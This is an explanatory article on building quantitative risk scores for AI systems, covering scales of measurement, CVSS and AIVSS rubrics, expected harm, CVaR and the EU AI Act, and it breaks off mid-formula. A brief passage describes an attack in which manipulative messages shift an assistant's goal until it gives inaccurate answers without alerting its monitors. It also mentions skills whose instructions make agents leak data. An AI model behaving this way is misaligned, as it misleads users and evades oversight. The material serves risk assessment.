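# Quantitative risk scores for AI systems: how to design them and what they should do in unforeseen situations

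## What a risk score for an AI system is

A risk score for an AI system is a number or graded level that represents how much harm the system may cause under stated conditions. It can be points out of ten, a label such as High, a failure rate in tests, or an expected loss in dollars per year. People calculate these scores to decide whether to release the system, restrict what it can do, insure it, or fix it first. People who score AI systems have borrowed from nuclear engineers, who in the 1970s estimated the yearly chance of a reactor accident, and from security specialists, who have graded software flaws from 0 to 10 since the 2000s.

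The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that AI developers made at a summit in Seoul all call for risk assessment of the most capable AI systems, but they largely leave the method undefined, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Two companies' "risk scores" can measure quite different quantities, so the terms need to be defined first.

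### The basic terms

A hazard is something that can cause harm, and a harm is the damage done. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses the ocean as an example of a hazard, and drowning in it is a harm. The hazard is the same whether a traveller crosses by rowboat or on the liner Queen Elizabeth, but the risk is lower on the liner because the crossing is far less likely to end in drowning.

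Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, and probability is how likely it is to happen. A car accident may leave someone bruised or dead, and each outcome has its own probability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put an individual's chance of injury on American roads at about one in 130 a year, and the chance of death at about one in 4,000. Exposure is how often a system has a chance to cause the harm, and to how many people. A daily commuter has more exposure than someone who drives only on Sundays. Small individual chances add up across a population, and the same study gave a total of about 55,000 road deaths a year. Similarly, if an AI system has millions of users, a fault that most of them never encounter can still cause harm every day.

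Inherent risk is the risk before counting safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after counting them. Kaplan and Garrick wrote risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so adding safeguards reduces the risk but never brings it to zero. They counted awareness alone as a safeguard, because a hole in the road around a blind corner poses less risk to drivers who know about it. The distinction between inherent and residual risk matters in practice for AI systems because the safeguard is often a filter or a human approval step that the buyer can switch off.

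A threshold is the score at which a decision changes. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022), Piorkowski, Hind and Richards of IBM give the example of blood sugar, which is normal below 140 milligrams per decilitre. They add that many thresholds depend on circumstances, as an acceptable driving speed depends on the road. In Kaplan and Garrick's view, nobody rational accepts a risk except for its benefit, so a threshold cannot be set by looking at the risk alone.

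Uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance variation that remains even when the probabilities are known, as with the next toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence can reduce it. For example, if a coin may be bent, a few hundred tosses will show roughly how often it lands heads. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, judge the uncertainty about advanced AI to be largely epistemic because the historical record is short, outsiders often lack access, and developers train these systems without a blueprint of their internal logic.

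A risk score depends on what the assessor knew. Kaplan and Garrick recall a man in Los Angeles whose mailbox contained a rattlesnake that other people had put there. He didn't know about the snake, so he would have said that reaching in was not risky. A score also holds only for its assessed conditions, meaning the uses, users, tools, settings and dates for which the assessor worked it out.

### What arithmetic a score permits

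*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) set out the usual classification of scales. An ordinal scale gives only an order. In the classic example, mineral hardness, one mineral ranks above another, but the distance between two ranks has no fixed meaning. An ordinal scale can be renumbered in any way that keeps the order, so a result is reliable only if it still holds after renumbering. The middle item of a ranked list stays in the middle, but an average can be badly misleading because it depends on the numbers chosen.

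Suppose assessors rate harms on five levels of severity. System A has one harm at level 1 and one at level 4, while system B has two at level 3. B looks worse because its average is 3 and A's is 2.5. If the assessors relabel the top two levels as 10 and 20, the order of the levels stays the same, but A's average rises to 5.5 and A looks worse, even though they have learned nothing new about either system.

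A ratio scale, such as length or money, has equal steps and a true zero, so sums, averages, products and phrases such as "twice as much" all make sense. Stevens placed Celsius temperature on an interval scale, which falls between ordinal and ratio scales. Its degrees are equal steps but its zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Dollars lost, people injured and failures per thousand conversations are ratio quantities, while severity levels from 1 to 5 are ordinal.

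This is mostly a problem when scorers multiply component scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a score between 1 and 64, and marks it down because a reader cannot tell how the developer arrives at the component scores. If the components are only ranks, a score of 32 does not mean twice the risk of a 16, and may not even mean a greater risk. The rubric in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), which grades language models' medical answers from 0 to 5, avoids this problem because it does not require the levels to be equally spaced. Its overall score is the highest severity in any of six categories of risky language, and a separate count gives the number of categories present.

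Stevens wrote that, strictly, nobody should average ordinal data, but that doing so often leads to fruitful results and that the error depends on how unequal the steps between ranks are. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson object to the classification more broadly in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. They complain that its current users ignore both the early criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. A moderate position seems right for risk scores. Average points may help a team choose which of forty systems to examine first, but an insurer cannot set a premium from them.

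### Three ways to produce a score

Assessors can award points from a rubric, measure how often the system fails in tests, or estimate expected harm from a model of how the harm would occur.

A rubric consists of fixed questions, points for each answer, and a rule for combining the points. Touzet and colleagues call this semi-quantitative because it assigns numbers to qualitative judgments. The best-known earlier example is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws and now has a related system for AI, called AIVSS. In the early 2000s, Cisco, Symantec and others each rated flaws by their own measures. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council (2004), which advised the US president, proposed CVSS as a common language. By September 2005, according to Cisco, an association of incident response teams called FIRST was maintaining it. CVSS scores run from 0 to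 10, and current versions divide them into named severity bands, such as High for 7.0 to 8.9.

The council described a CVSS score in 2004 as representing "overall severity and risk", but the *Vulnerability Metrics* page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database now states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." Much of this difference comes from which part of the system people use. The council designed a base group of metrics for the flaw itself, a second group for how urgent it was at a given time, and a third for the user's own environment. Only the final adjusted score was meant to represent risk. The database publishes only base scores, which measure the general severity of a flaw and don't account for a particular user's exposure to it.

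Failure rates come from machine learning, where developers have long judged a model by running it on test data and counting its errors. Piorkowski and colleagues point to existing measures of accuracy, fairness, privacy and resistance to attack, with more than 70 for fairness alone. For a language model, the assessor sends test conversations and an automated judge, usually another language model, decides which replies count as failures. The resulting rate is a ratio quantity and easy to work with, but it doesn't measure how bad each failure is or how many people will encounter it. Touzet and colleagues similarly argue that a capability score can only be an input to a risk model, because it has no units of harm or likelihood.

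A scenario model supplies those units. It is a chain of steps from hazard to harm, with a probability or quantity at each step, and is usually used to calculate expected harm, which is the probability of each possible harm times its severity, summed over all of them. The approach owes most to the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. None of the roughly 50 commercial reactors of the relevant type then running in the United States had had an accident that released significant radioactivity, so the team could not estimate the risk by counting accidents. Instead, they broke the accident into parts using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one such system to the pump failures, valve failures and operator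 errors that could cause it, and the team had data on those. By combining the two, they estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

The figure was poorly received, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website by its historian, Thomas Wellock. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected that the executive summary played down the uncertainty. The commission disowned that summary. Then in 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down because of a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the original study had identified as significant contributors to the risk. Regulators gradually took up the method again. The study's account of how accidents happen had held up better than its probability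 estimates, and the same may be true of an AI scenario model that produces a single number, stated with confidence.

Kaplan and Garrick turned this kind of analysis into a general definition. They wrote that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer gives a scenario, a likelihood and a consequence, and the risk is the whole list of these triplets. Later definitions are shorter. The EU AI Act, for instance, defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows that "combination" can be read in several ways. The most common reading is multiplication, which Kaplan and Garrick called misleading. One chance in a thousand of losing a million dollars has the same expected harm as the certain loss of a thousand dollars, but few firms would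 treat the two alike. Kaplan and Garrick wanted decision-makers to see a curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of damage. A single figure is now more common because it is easier to compare with a threshold.

### Who uses scores, and the case for numbers

Companies that deploy AI use scores to decide whether a system is fit to release and what to fix first. Piorkowski and colleagues note that a regulator wants to see that the system meets each legal criterion, while the manager who owns it wants to know what the result means for revenue. One summary may not serve both. Security teams use CVSS to grade the flaws on their own machines and to help decide which to repair first. Some thresholds are binding. According to FIRST's *User Guide* to CVSS, merchants that process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a flaw scored 4.0 or higher. Insurers need to know how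 often losses occur and how much they cost, which a rating of High or Medium does not provide.

Piorkowski and colleagues argue for measuring AI risk in numbers because organisations often have an AI model, perhaps from a vendor, and no record of how it was built. A home buyer in a similar position hires an inspector, who examines the house as it stands, with instruments, and writes a report. Assessors could examine an AI system in the same way if they can send it inputs and look at the outputs. Standard measurements would let buyers compare systems and let regulators write rules that companies can check themselves against, as US law already does with limits on the energy use of refrigerators.

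They want numbers to be used alongside description, not to replace it. A doctor tests a patient's blood and also asks how the patient feels, and what the doctor learns from one may prompt more of the other. They say qualitative assessment is broader and can find problems that a fixed set of tests would miss. This is an argument from analogy, with no trial to show that people who have scores make better decisions. They also admit the analogy's weakest point, which is that home inspectors and doctors have settled measures and AI assessors mostly do not.

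CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, argues instead that its own field should go straight from qualitative evidence to an action. "Decisions are not numbers," it writes in *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*. CVSS scores, for example, were designed to be accurate to within about half a point, so a flaw scored 8.9, just below the 9.0 threshold for Critical, is really about 60 percent High and 40 percent Critical. CERT/CC accepts that numbers are more useful where people have data and agree on how to measure, but thinks the handling of software flaws meets neither condition. AI systems vary a good deal in how well they meet these conditions. A shop can count its chatbot's billing errors and price them, while nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks.

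### The refund assistant

The calculations from here on use one invented example. A retailer runs a language-model assistant that answers customers' questions, has access to their records and can issue refunds without staff approval. The retailer worries about two harms: a refund to someone not entitled to one, and the disclosure of one customer's private data to another person. Before launch, the retailer ran test conversations and had an automated judge mark the failures.

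| Fact about the refund assistant (invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Conversations per year | 1,000,000 |
| Test conversations | 3,000 |
| Wrong refunds flagged by the automated judge | 45 |
| Disclosures of private data flagged by the judge | 0 |
| Cost of one wrong refund | $40 |
| Cost of one disclosure | $2,000 |

The hazards are the power to issue refunds and the access to customer records. The two costs measure severity in dollars, which is a ratio scale, and the million conversations measure exposure. The 45 is the number the judge flagged. A judge can miss a wrong refund or flag a correct one, so the true number may be higher or lower.

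## Choosing what the score measures

Several different measures based on the 45 wrong refunds in the retailer's test could be called a "risk score", such as the language model's failure rate, the whole assistant's yearly losses, or its extra losses compared with the staff who used to handle refunds. Piorkowski and colleagues call a metric valid if it measures what the assessor wants to evaluate. Someone has to write that down before anyone can check validity. This means specifying the object being scored, the event to count, the period, the exposure, the baseline and the unit of severity, then choosing a rule for combining probability with severity.

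### The object

The same language model can write birthday messages for one company and pay refunds for another. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a method for monitoring AI risk continually, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour. Risk in this sense is not a fixed property of a model, because it can change with the data, the computing resources or the conditions of deployment. A risk score for a model alone therefore needs a stated use, since without one it measures capability. The EU's AI Act reflects this difference by regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) summarises it.

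For the refund assistant, the system includes the model, its instructions, the refund tool, the access to customer records and any filters. The retailer can make the system less risky without changing the model by requiring staff approval for every refund above $20. The assessor also has to decide where the system ends. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, so that a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts. Voluntary scores need a similar rule, because a component that reads receipts and a component that approves payments might each look harmless even if a forged receipt can pass through both.

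CVSS rates one software flaw at a time, so a system with forty Medium flaws has forty scores but none for the system as a whole. The term "risk score" also has an unrelated meaning. *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, by Cen, Siderius and colleagues, uses it for a number that an AI system assigns to a person, such as a loan applicant's chance of default.

A score can also measure a company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research organisation SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers, the documents that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. It used 65 weighted criteria derived from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which had criticised developers for ignoring the established literature on risk management. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.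 One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, for example in dollars of damage from cyberattacks or deaths from biological weapons. Each criterion is scored from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, and wording such as "we will" earns more than "we may consider".

| Group of criteria | Median company | Best company | Best provision on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
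| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Overall scores ran from 34 percent for Anthropic down to 8 percent for Cohere. The last column shows a hypothetical company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion. That company would have scored three times the median. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified.

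These grades rate written commitments, and a higher grade is better. They do not measure harm, so Anthropic's 34 percent and Cohere's 8 percent do not show whose models are more dangerous. SaferAI acknowledges that a company could earn marks for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high for any model to reach, and that companies may not keep their promises. For instance, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

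Companies' rankings also depend on what is being scored. SaferAI placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 21 percent against 20. AI Lab Watch, which looks at other evidence as well as frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which it ranked third, and that it graded a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. A regulator could use SaferAI's grades to see what companies have promised, but an insurer would learn little from them about likely losses.

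### The event, the period and the exposure

A probability is ambiguous until someone defines the event. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall illustrate this in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* with a forecast of a 40 percent chance of rain. The forecast might mean that it rained on 40 percent of similar days in the past, or that rain will fall for 40 percent of the day, in which case some rain is nearly certain. For an AI system, the event could be "this interaction causes harm" or "at least one interaction causes harm this year".

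Suppose each of the refund assistant's conversations has a one-in-a-million chance of disclosing a customer's private data. If conversations are independent, the chance of at least one disclosure in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

With a million conversations a year, the chance of no disclosures in a year is 0.999999 raised to the millionth power, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 63 percent.

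| Period | Conversations | Chance of at least one disclosure | Expected disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | 0.0001% | 0.000001 |
| One day | about 2,740 | 0.27% | 0.0027 |
| One month | about 83,000 | 8% | 0.083 |
| One year | 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| Five years | 5,000,000 | 99.3% | 5 |

Every row describes the same assistant. A supplier might prefer to advertise the first row, while a data protection officer would plan around the fourth. The expected number of disclosures is usually easier to work with because it grows in proportion to use. If the number of conversations doubles, expected disclosures per year rise from one to two, but the chance of at least one rises only from 63 to 86 percent.

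The 63 percent also assumes that the conversations are independent. Disclosures might instead come in batches, such as when a faulty update exposes 100 customers' records at once. If a batch of 100 occurs on average once a century, the retailer still averages one disclosure a year, but the chance of any disclosure in a given year is only about 1 percent. The assessor should therefore state whether the score counts incidents, conversations or affected customers.

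Defining the event too narrowly can also hide frequent minor harms. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts. A single post may affect a user's mental health only slightly and is unlikely to cause harm, but thousands of posts together may have a significant effect.

The definition of the event may also need to describe the person using the system. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that developers' thresholds often leave unclear whether the person using the model to attack a well-defended target is a novice or an expert. An evaluation that leaves out expert attackers may underestimate the risk. Thresholds can also be vague about whether they apply to the model's capability alone or to capability combined with the attacker's surroundings.

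Exposure has to include people who never use the system. When the refund assistant discloses private data, the victim is usually a customer who was not in the conversation. If the retailer has 500,000 customers and expects one disclosure a year, an average customer has a one-in-500,000 chance of being the victim that year. The retailer may consider that risk negligible for each customer but still need to prepare for a disclosure. The average can also be misleading if most disclosures involve customers who share a name with someone else. The AI Act's *Article 7* requires the European Commission, when it considers adding a use to the Act's high-risk list, to look at how widely people use the system, whether the harm falls disproportionately on a particular group, and whether those affected can realistically opt out.

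### The baseline

A score can measure total risk or marginal risk, which is the difference from a chosen baseline. Suppose the retailer's staff used to pay wrong refunds in 1 percent of conversations. If the automated judge's count of 45 in 3,000 is correct, the assistant does so in 1.5 percent, or 15,000 wrong refunds a year, at a cost of $600,000. Compared with the staff, the assistant adds 5,000 wrong refunds and $200,000. If an earlier version of the assistant had a rate of 1.4 percent, the new version adds only 1,000 wrong refunds and $40,000. The retailer needs the total to budget for losses, the comparison with staff to decide whether to replace them, and the comparison with the earlier version to decide whether to install the update.

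*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, and total risk where AI creates a new one. It also recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people.

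According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established safety-critical industries usually compare risk with fixed criteria, while developers of the most capable AI models increasingly use marginal risk and measure it from different baselines. If the baseline is the latest model on the market, it moves up with every release. Under a rule that lets each new model be up to 10 percent riskier than the one before, ten releases that each add the full 10 percent would lead to a model about 2.6 times as risky as the original. The paper compares this to the story of the frog that fails to notice the water heating up.

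Comparing with other models is still useful in release decisions, because withholding a model prevents little harm if people can already download an equally capable one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that the comparison can be valuable, but warns that it could let total risk grow exponentially. It particularly objects to developers justifying the release of a downloadable model by comparing it with their own previous release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out a related problem with comparing against competitors' future models, which is that each company could justify reckless behaviour by predicting that its rivals will be reckless.

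A baseline without AI does not rise when new models are released. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. This doesn't work in the same way for scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, because those scenarios can't happen without AI. For harms that already exist, the safest practice is to report both the total risk and the increase over a no-AI baseline, and to give the date of any comparison with other models.

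### The unit of severity

Dollars suit wrong refunds because the loss is already an amount of money. A disclosure is harder to price. The retailer's figure of $2,000 might cover its investigation and legal costs but not a customer's fear that someone will misuse the data. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred to a country outside the EU. A score based on such awards would rate the same disclosure well below $2,000.

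Gasiola and colleagues give three reasons why severity is hard to measure when the harm is to a fundamental right. Some harms, such as a loss of privacy, leave no visible evidence. People value the same thing differently, as when a family home means more to its owner than its market price. And a system's effects may spread through millions of later decisions that nobody can trace. Some legal scholars go further and argue that measuring the value of a fundamental right is self-contradictory. In its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission concluded that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money.

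Gasiola and colleagues reply that severity can be ordinal. Courts already rank interferences with rights when they decide, for example, that protecting personal data outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case. If one interest outweighs a second in one case and the second outweighs a third in another, a ranking begins to emerge. Assessors could combine these rankings with a few broad levels, such as low, medium, high and very high.

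Ranking harms on a four-level scale is a good reply to the claim that nobody can compare harms to rights with one another, but the assessor cannot meaningfully multiply ranks by probabilities. Suppose one system has a 1 in 500 chance of a very high harm and another has a 1 in 10 chance of a medium one. If the four levels count as 1, 2, 4 and 8, the first system scores 0.016 and the second 0.2. If they count as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the first scores 2 and the second 1. The harms are in the same order both times, but a different system comes out as riskier. Ranks are enough for a rule that depends only on whether a harm is above a certain level.

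### Combining probability and severity

Gasiola and colleagues begin with expected harm, one possible reading of the Act's "combination". Expected harm works well for frequent losses that can be added up, such as wrong refunds. But it can give a low score to a catastrophe that is improbable enough.

An average also leaves out how much outcomes vary. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, illustrate this with a common legal test for hiring, which a tool fails if it selects any group at less than 80 percent of the rate of the most-selected group. They compare two cases where the average ratio is 85 percent, just above the threshold. The chance of failing is over 60 percent greater in the case with more variation. If the average is 75 percent, below the threshold, more variation makes failure less likely. Of the 21 common fairness metrics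 they reviewed, only one could quantify this kind of uncertainty.

Consider two imaginary systems. System A has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing 1,000 deaths, and otherwise causes none. System B has a 10 percent chance each year of causing one death. Expected harm cannot separate them:

- System A: 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 deaths a year
- System B: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 deaths a year

Under severity-first screening, the assessor estimates severity first, then estimates probabilities only for systems above a severity cutoff. This saves work, since probabilities are often the hardest to estimate. Suppose the cutoff is 100 deaths, and any system that passes it counts as high-risk if its expected harm is above 0.05 deaths a year. System A is then high-risk, while the cutoff excludes system B. Under probability-first screening with a cutoff of 1 percent a year and the same test of expected harm,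 system B is high-risk and the cutoff excludes system A.

The order matters because each procedure discards systems that the other would have examined. If the assessor applied both cutoffs to every system, the order would make no difference, and neither A nor B would pass. Severity-first screening can miss frequent small harms, including those that add up over millions of users. One remedy is to measure severity by the total yearly harm to everyone affected, but the assessor then needs to find out how often the harm occurs, which is part of the work the screen was meant to avoid.

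Another approach is to measure the worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average result in a specified worst fraction of cases, as *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) explains. Over 10,000 years of operation, the worst 5 percent are the 500 years with the most deaths. System A has 1,000 deaths in one year and none in the others, so its worst 500 years average two deaths. System B has one death in each of about 1,000 years, so its worst 500 years average one.

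| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Severity-first screening | High-risk | Dropped at the first step |
| Probability-first screening | Dropped at the first step | High-risk |
| CVaR, worst 10% of years | 1 death | 1 death |
| CVaR, worst 5% of years | 2 deaths | 1 death |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% of years | 100 deaths | 1 death |

CVaR therefore depends heavily on the fraction chosen. At 10 percent the systems look equal, and at 0.1 percent system A looks a hundred times worse. There is no standard fraction for AI. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model to work at different CVaR levels but offers no rule for choosing the level in a given deployment. It suggests that future work could base the choice on data about people's behaviour or preferences.

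The formula also needs care when most outcomes are zero. *SHARP* (2026), which compares language models on the worst 5 percent of test prompts, finds the value at risk, the level that 95 percent of results do not exceed, and averages all results at or above it. This is reasonable when scores vary continuously. But system A's value at risk is zero deaths, so every year is at or above it and the average is only 0.1. The formula gives one death for system B, so it would rank B as ten times worse than A, even though the worst 5 percent of A's years are twice as bad as B's. Averaging exactly the worst 500 of 10,000 years avoids this mistake.

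Measuring the worst cases can also require a lot of testing. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* notes that most test runs of a language-model agent never reach the situations that lead to the worst failures, such as a tool returning a wrong value. Most of the testing therefore reveals little about those failures.

Scores that multiply probability by severity are hard to apply to human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if an assessor treats the severity of an existential catastrophe as infinite, even a negligible probability makes the risk infinite. Every system that might cause one would then get the same score, even if some were much safer than others. The paper recommends a principle from British safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This gives developers a reason to keep adding safeguards, but it does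 not produce a number for comparing systems. An assessor who needs one could count deaths, which are finite, or report the probability of the catastrophe separately.

### How the EU AI Act combines them

None of these rules includes the benefits of a system or the cost of regulating it. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act considers both through what they call a balancing analysis. The regulator first weighs the system's expected harm without regulation against the benefits of its purpose, then weighs how much regulation would reduce that harm against what it would cost companies and authorities. The system goes into the lowest risk class that keeps the balanced risk acceptable. For example, a requirement that costs €1 million a year is worthwhile if it reduces expected harm from €5 million to €1 million, but not if the expected harm was only €500,000.

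They cite the Act's exceptions as evidence. The Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, but allows them for medical or safety reasons and then classes them as high-risk. The purpose changes the system's risk class, even though the intrusion on the employee may be just as great.

They also argue that the Act puts severity before probability. It bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, because of how severely this interferes with people's rights, regardless of the probability of harm. A pure expected-harm rule could rate a very severe but improbable interference as low risk. Annex III of the Act lists uses with severe potential effects, such as scoring job applicants, and treats them as high-risk. On their reading, a low probability of harm can remove a system from the high-risk class only after that step, through an exemption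 in Article 6(3).

The Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, make this last step less convincing. They describe a system's intended purpose as "the only relevant determinant" of whether it falls under Annex III. A provider can then use the exemption only if the system meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves work that a person has already completed;
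- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review;
- it prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a commentary on the guidelines, the four conditions are exhaustive, and a provider whose system meets one does not have to assess separately whether it poses a significant risk. So a tool for scheduling job interviews can be exempt while a tool for scoring candidates' answers is high-risk, and neither provider has to estimate a probability. The guidelines are non-binding drafts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how the exemption applies.

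Lawmakers seem to consider probability mainly when they write the list of high-risk uses. Recital 52 of the AI Act says that this choice should take into account both the severity and the probability of harm. Before the Commission adds a use, Article 7 requires it to consider any harm that has already occurred, how easily that harm could be reversed, and the size and likelihood of the benefits. This supports the balancing analysis better than a strict severity-first order. The Act's "high-risk" label therefore applies to a kind of use, so two products with very different failure rates can both carry it.

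The label is closer to inherent risk than to residual risk. According to the European Commission, a provider cannot lower a system's class just by requiring a person to approve its outputs, because approval doesn't change the system's purpose. Safeguards count later, when the provider of a high-risk system has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. This requirement applies from December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", where companies that assess themselves choose whichever interpretation gives the lowest risk.

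Annex III does not list refunds for shoppers, so the retailer's assistant would probably not be high-risk under the Act even if it lost millions of dollars. The retailer has to choose its own measure. It can score the whole assistant over a year in which it handles a million conversations, counting each wrong refund and each customer whose data the assistant discloses, and use the total expected cost in dollars. The retailer should report the worst outcomes separately, because a large disclosure could cost far more than an average year's losses.

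## Scoring by rubric: points, weights and bands

The retailer could score its refund assistant with a rubric before running any tests, because a rubric needs only answers to fixed questions. One rubric for this kind of system is the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. It covers AI agents, which plan and then act through tools, such as a payment system. Huang (2026), the project's leader, announced the latest version on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

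AIVSS gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. The assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS base score, adds points for what the agent can do, then reduces the total if there are effective safeguards.

### The CVSS base score

To get a base score under CVSS version 4.0, the assessor answers eleven multiple-choice questions about the flaw. Five are about the attack, including whether it works over the internet and whether the attacker needs an account. The other six are about damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether data and actions are still correct) and availability, first in the flawed system and then in the systems connected to it. The questions about connected systems matter for AI agents because an attacker who takes over one agent can often reach others through it. OWASP does not accept scores from the older version 3.1, which lacks this separate set of questions.

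FIRST, which maintains CVSS, grouped about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 sets instead of giving each answer a fixed number of points (*CVSS v4.0 User Guide*, 2023). The combinations include answers to optional questions about current threats and the user's own environment. Experts compared the sets, and FIRST used their comparisons to order the sets from least to most severe. Experts then chose the boundaries between the severity bands. A calculator looks up the score for a flaw's set and subtracts a little if the flaw is milder than the worst one in the set.

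AIVSS starts from the unadjusted base score, which is based on worst-case assumptions about where people use the software. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* warns that users who skip the adjustments may set poor priorities.

In goal manipulation, one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker sends an online assistant a series of carefully worded messages that gradually change its goal. The assistant then gives inaccurate answers without alerting the people who monitor it. The attack works over the internet and needs no account, but it is difficult and does little damage, so its base score is 2.1 (Low).

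Even this base score of 2.1 is probably too low. OWASP lowered it by answering that the attack needs active "user interaction", because the attacker has to hold a conversation. But CVSS counts only interaction by people other than the attacker. In another example where the attacker sends the agent a message, OWASP answered that no interaction was needed.

### Adding points for the agent's capabilities

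The same flaw can do more damage in a more capable system. OWASP's example is SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. OWASP gives the flaw a base score of 8.0 and considers it dangerous even in a passive reporting tool, but says its severity should rise from High to Critical in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor without asking anyone.

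*SkillVetBench* (2026) offers some support for the idea. It assesses skills (installable packages that extend what an agent can do) using both CVSS and a rubric designed for agents. Its data-exposure and supply-chain categories scored only 1.84 and 2.30 under CVSS, but both were rated "Suspicious" under the agent rubric. The danger came from instructions that could make the agent leak data and from components the agent loaded while running, and CVSS captures neither well. Comparing two rubrics doesn't show how much harm such skills cause in practice.

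AIVSS measures capability with ten factors. Each factor scores 0 if the agent lacks the characteristic, 0.5 if it has a limited form, and 1 if it has the full form. OWASP explained in the previous version, v0.5, that it chose three levels to make scoring repeatable and less ambiguous. The last column below shows the refund assistant's scores, based on a few assumptions about how the retailer set it up.

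| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | It acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | It has read-only tools or none | It has broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | It accepts only structured inputs | Plain-language requests directly drive its actions | 1 |
| Context | It does not use information about its surroundings | Broad information about its surroundings drives its decisions | 0.5 |
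| Non-determinism | The same input always gives the same result | Results vary widely, with weak guardrails | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Logs fully explain its actions | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It remembers across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | It uses one fixed account | It can take on other roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It works within a complex group of agents | 0 |
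| Self-modification | Its setup is fixed | It can change its tools or write and run code | 0 |
| **Factor sum** | | | **4.5** |

The assessor then applies two formulas:

uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

score = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

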